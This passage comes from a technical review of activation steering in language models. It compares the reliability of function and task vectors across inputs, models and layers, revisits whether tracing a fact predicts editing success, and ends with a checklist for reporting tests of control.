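One injection at the final colon often affects only the first part of an answer, so the model may start the task correctly but not continue it. Li and colleagues therefore suggest injecting the task again wherever a new subtask begins. They also suggest intervening at several layers for tasks such as counting, where the model must track intermediate results.

Adding the same vector repeatedly doesn't help if it lacks what the task needs. For answers of several tokens, Yanaka and Yamamoto added the function vector again at each generated token, but it still worked poorly on scope. Tikhonov and colleagues instead used a new vector for each step on their car records, which made the correct next token much more likely.

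Even there, small failures add up. If the steps were independent, the six measured probabilities would multiply to only about a 12 percent chance of getting every step right. The true chance could be higher, since some descriptions are probably easy at every step, but scoring each step separately makes control of the whole answer look better than it is.

The controller also has to detect where each subtask starts. A colon or comma marks the place in a structured record, but ordinary prose often has no such marker. The controller must also stop at the right point, or the model may go on to translate a whole sentence when only one word was needed, as sometimes happened with Todd and colleagues' French vector.

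### How steering varies between inputs

Most of the accuracies so far are averages, which can hide inputs that steering makes worse. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's traits and attitudes, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the intended answer changed as they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the questions.

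Some of the variation came from the letter of the intended answer rather than the trait. Steering worked better for "A" in some sets and for "B" in others. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they made the vectors, so balanced training data don't remove this bias.

They also used the vectors with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors often transferred, and worked best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for replacing a behaviour, because steering is most useful where the model would otherwise do something different.

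Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes, using 36 such sets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For an input x, they defined the preference as

s(x) = score of the intended answer − score of the other answer

where the scores are the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The effect of steering is s(x) with the vector minus s(x) without it. Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with five demonstrations. All seven kinds had a positive average effect, yet about a third of the inputs moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the sets.

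The average change can still be positive when this happens. If two thirds of inputs gain 3 units and one third lose 1.5, the average gain is 1.5. The direction of a change also doesn't determine the answer. If the preference for the intended answer falls from 5 to 4, the model still gives that answer, and if it rises from −5 to −4, the model still gives the other one. A useful report therefore includes both the change in preference and the change in answers.

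Two measurements that can be made before steering a model predicted where steering would be reliable. The steering vector is the average of the difference vectors from each pair of answers in the training data. Steering worked better when these difference vectors pointed in similar directions, and when the activity for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. They expect the same of function vectors but did not test them.

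For tasks learned from demonstrations, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, provide the widest comparison. They tested function vectors in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and task vectors in most of the same models. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and four other languages. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations in which a vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy with five demonstrations:

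| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These tasks are among the easiest in the literature, and Da Silva and colleagues report every result at the best layer they found for that model and task. Even so, default function vectors came within 10 percent of ordinary performance in only a fifth of cases. The failures had no clear relation to the models' architecture. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Task vectors were more consistent in large models, and worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

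These figures show how reliability varies between models and tasks but not between inputs, and Nadaf's results have the same limitation. Steering lowered average accuracy in at most 1 percent of cases, and the average gain ranged from 25 to 41 percentage points across models. But as Nadaf points out, steering could still have worsened the answers to individual inputs. For in-context tasks, counting the answers that were right before steering and wrong after it would show how often this happens.

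### Finding a site and choosing one to edit

Research on facts suggests that the place where a model represents a task may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared locating and editing for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as which country Paris is in.

To locate a fact, they added noise to the name "Paris", which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the original activity in the feed-forward blocks of five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by

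(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. This is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved.

Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if facts are best edited where the model stores them. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

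Much of the variance behind the first number may be the difference between the last layer and the rest, because edits scored above 96 percent on average at every other layer tested. There is also little variation for tracing to predict where nearly every edit succeeds. The result still counts against using tracing to choose which layer to edit, because editing worked at layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact.

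A plausible reason is that tracing tests whether activity at a site can restore the right answer, while an edit has to produce a new answer strong enough to override whatever else the model computes. Hase and colleagues tried a version of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the name. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

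The warning applies only partly to tasks. Editing a fact permanently changes the model's weights, while steering changes its activations during a single run. More importantly, Hendel and colleagues used patching both to find their site and to control the task. Their success in finding the site is therefore direct evidence that it can be used for control, at least for starting a task.

A probe can identify a task at tokens where patching fails, and trained vectors can induce a task at layers where the model itself may never set it. Similarly, a head that helps to start a task when patched may not be the right one to ablate to remove it.

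### Changing several sites, and what it costs

A distributed representation can still be controlled, because an intervention can be distributed too. For one pair of tasks, replacing the outputs of all five demonstrations worked where replacing just one failed. Putting each head's output back in its own place worked better than adding the sum of the outputs, and task operators recovered abilities that fixed vectors missed. Even when a representation is spread over many heads, one injection can be enough. Da Silva and colleagues needed the outputs of at least 128 heads to make a Mistral model name capitals, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of all the heads. They added these outputs as one vector at one site.

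These results are evidence against the claim that distributed tasks can't be controlled, but most of them concern starting a task, and replacing one task with another by intervening at all the demonstrations failed for most pairs of tasks. Removing a task is harder than starting one because removal has to work at every site that could supply the task, while starting a task needs only one effective route.

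Controlling a task also takes many runs to calibrate. For each function vector, Da Silva and colleagues tried up to eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, which makes up to 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. The best settings varied between models and tasks, so the search must be repeated for each. Picking the best-scoring setting can also overstate its accuracy. With 50 test words, a setting that is right 80 percent of the time has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the best of many such settings could easily score 90 percent by chance. Fitting Bigelow and colleagues' formula takes 72,500 runs for each trait and model, because it uses 29 strengths, 25 numbers of demonstrations and 100 prompts.

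Steering can also have side effects. Braun and colleagues cite work in which steering modestly lowered performance on other tasks. In a longer account of the same research, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) notes that strong steering can also degrade the quality of text. Steering strongly enough to override many demonstrations may therefore make the model write badly. Checking for side effects takes further work because they may appear on inputs unrelated to the task.

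A test of reliable control should report:

- which of the four aims it concerns, with accuracy on both the old task and the new one;
- how many inputs moved the wrong way, and how many answers changed from right to wrong;
- results with few and many demonstrations, and in formats that played no part in making the vector;
- accuracy on unrelated tasks and the quality of ordinary text, at the same steering strength;
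- every part of a long answer, and how often the whole answer is right;
- how many settings the researchers tried, with final scores on data they did not use to choose among them;
- the same measurements for a random vector of equal length, a vector for another task, and a plain instruction in the prompt.
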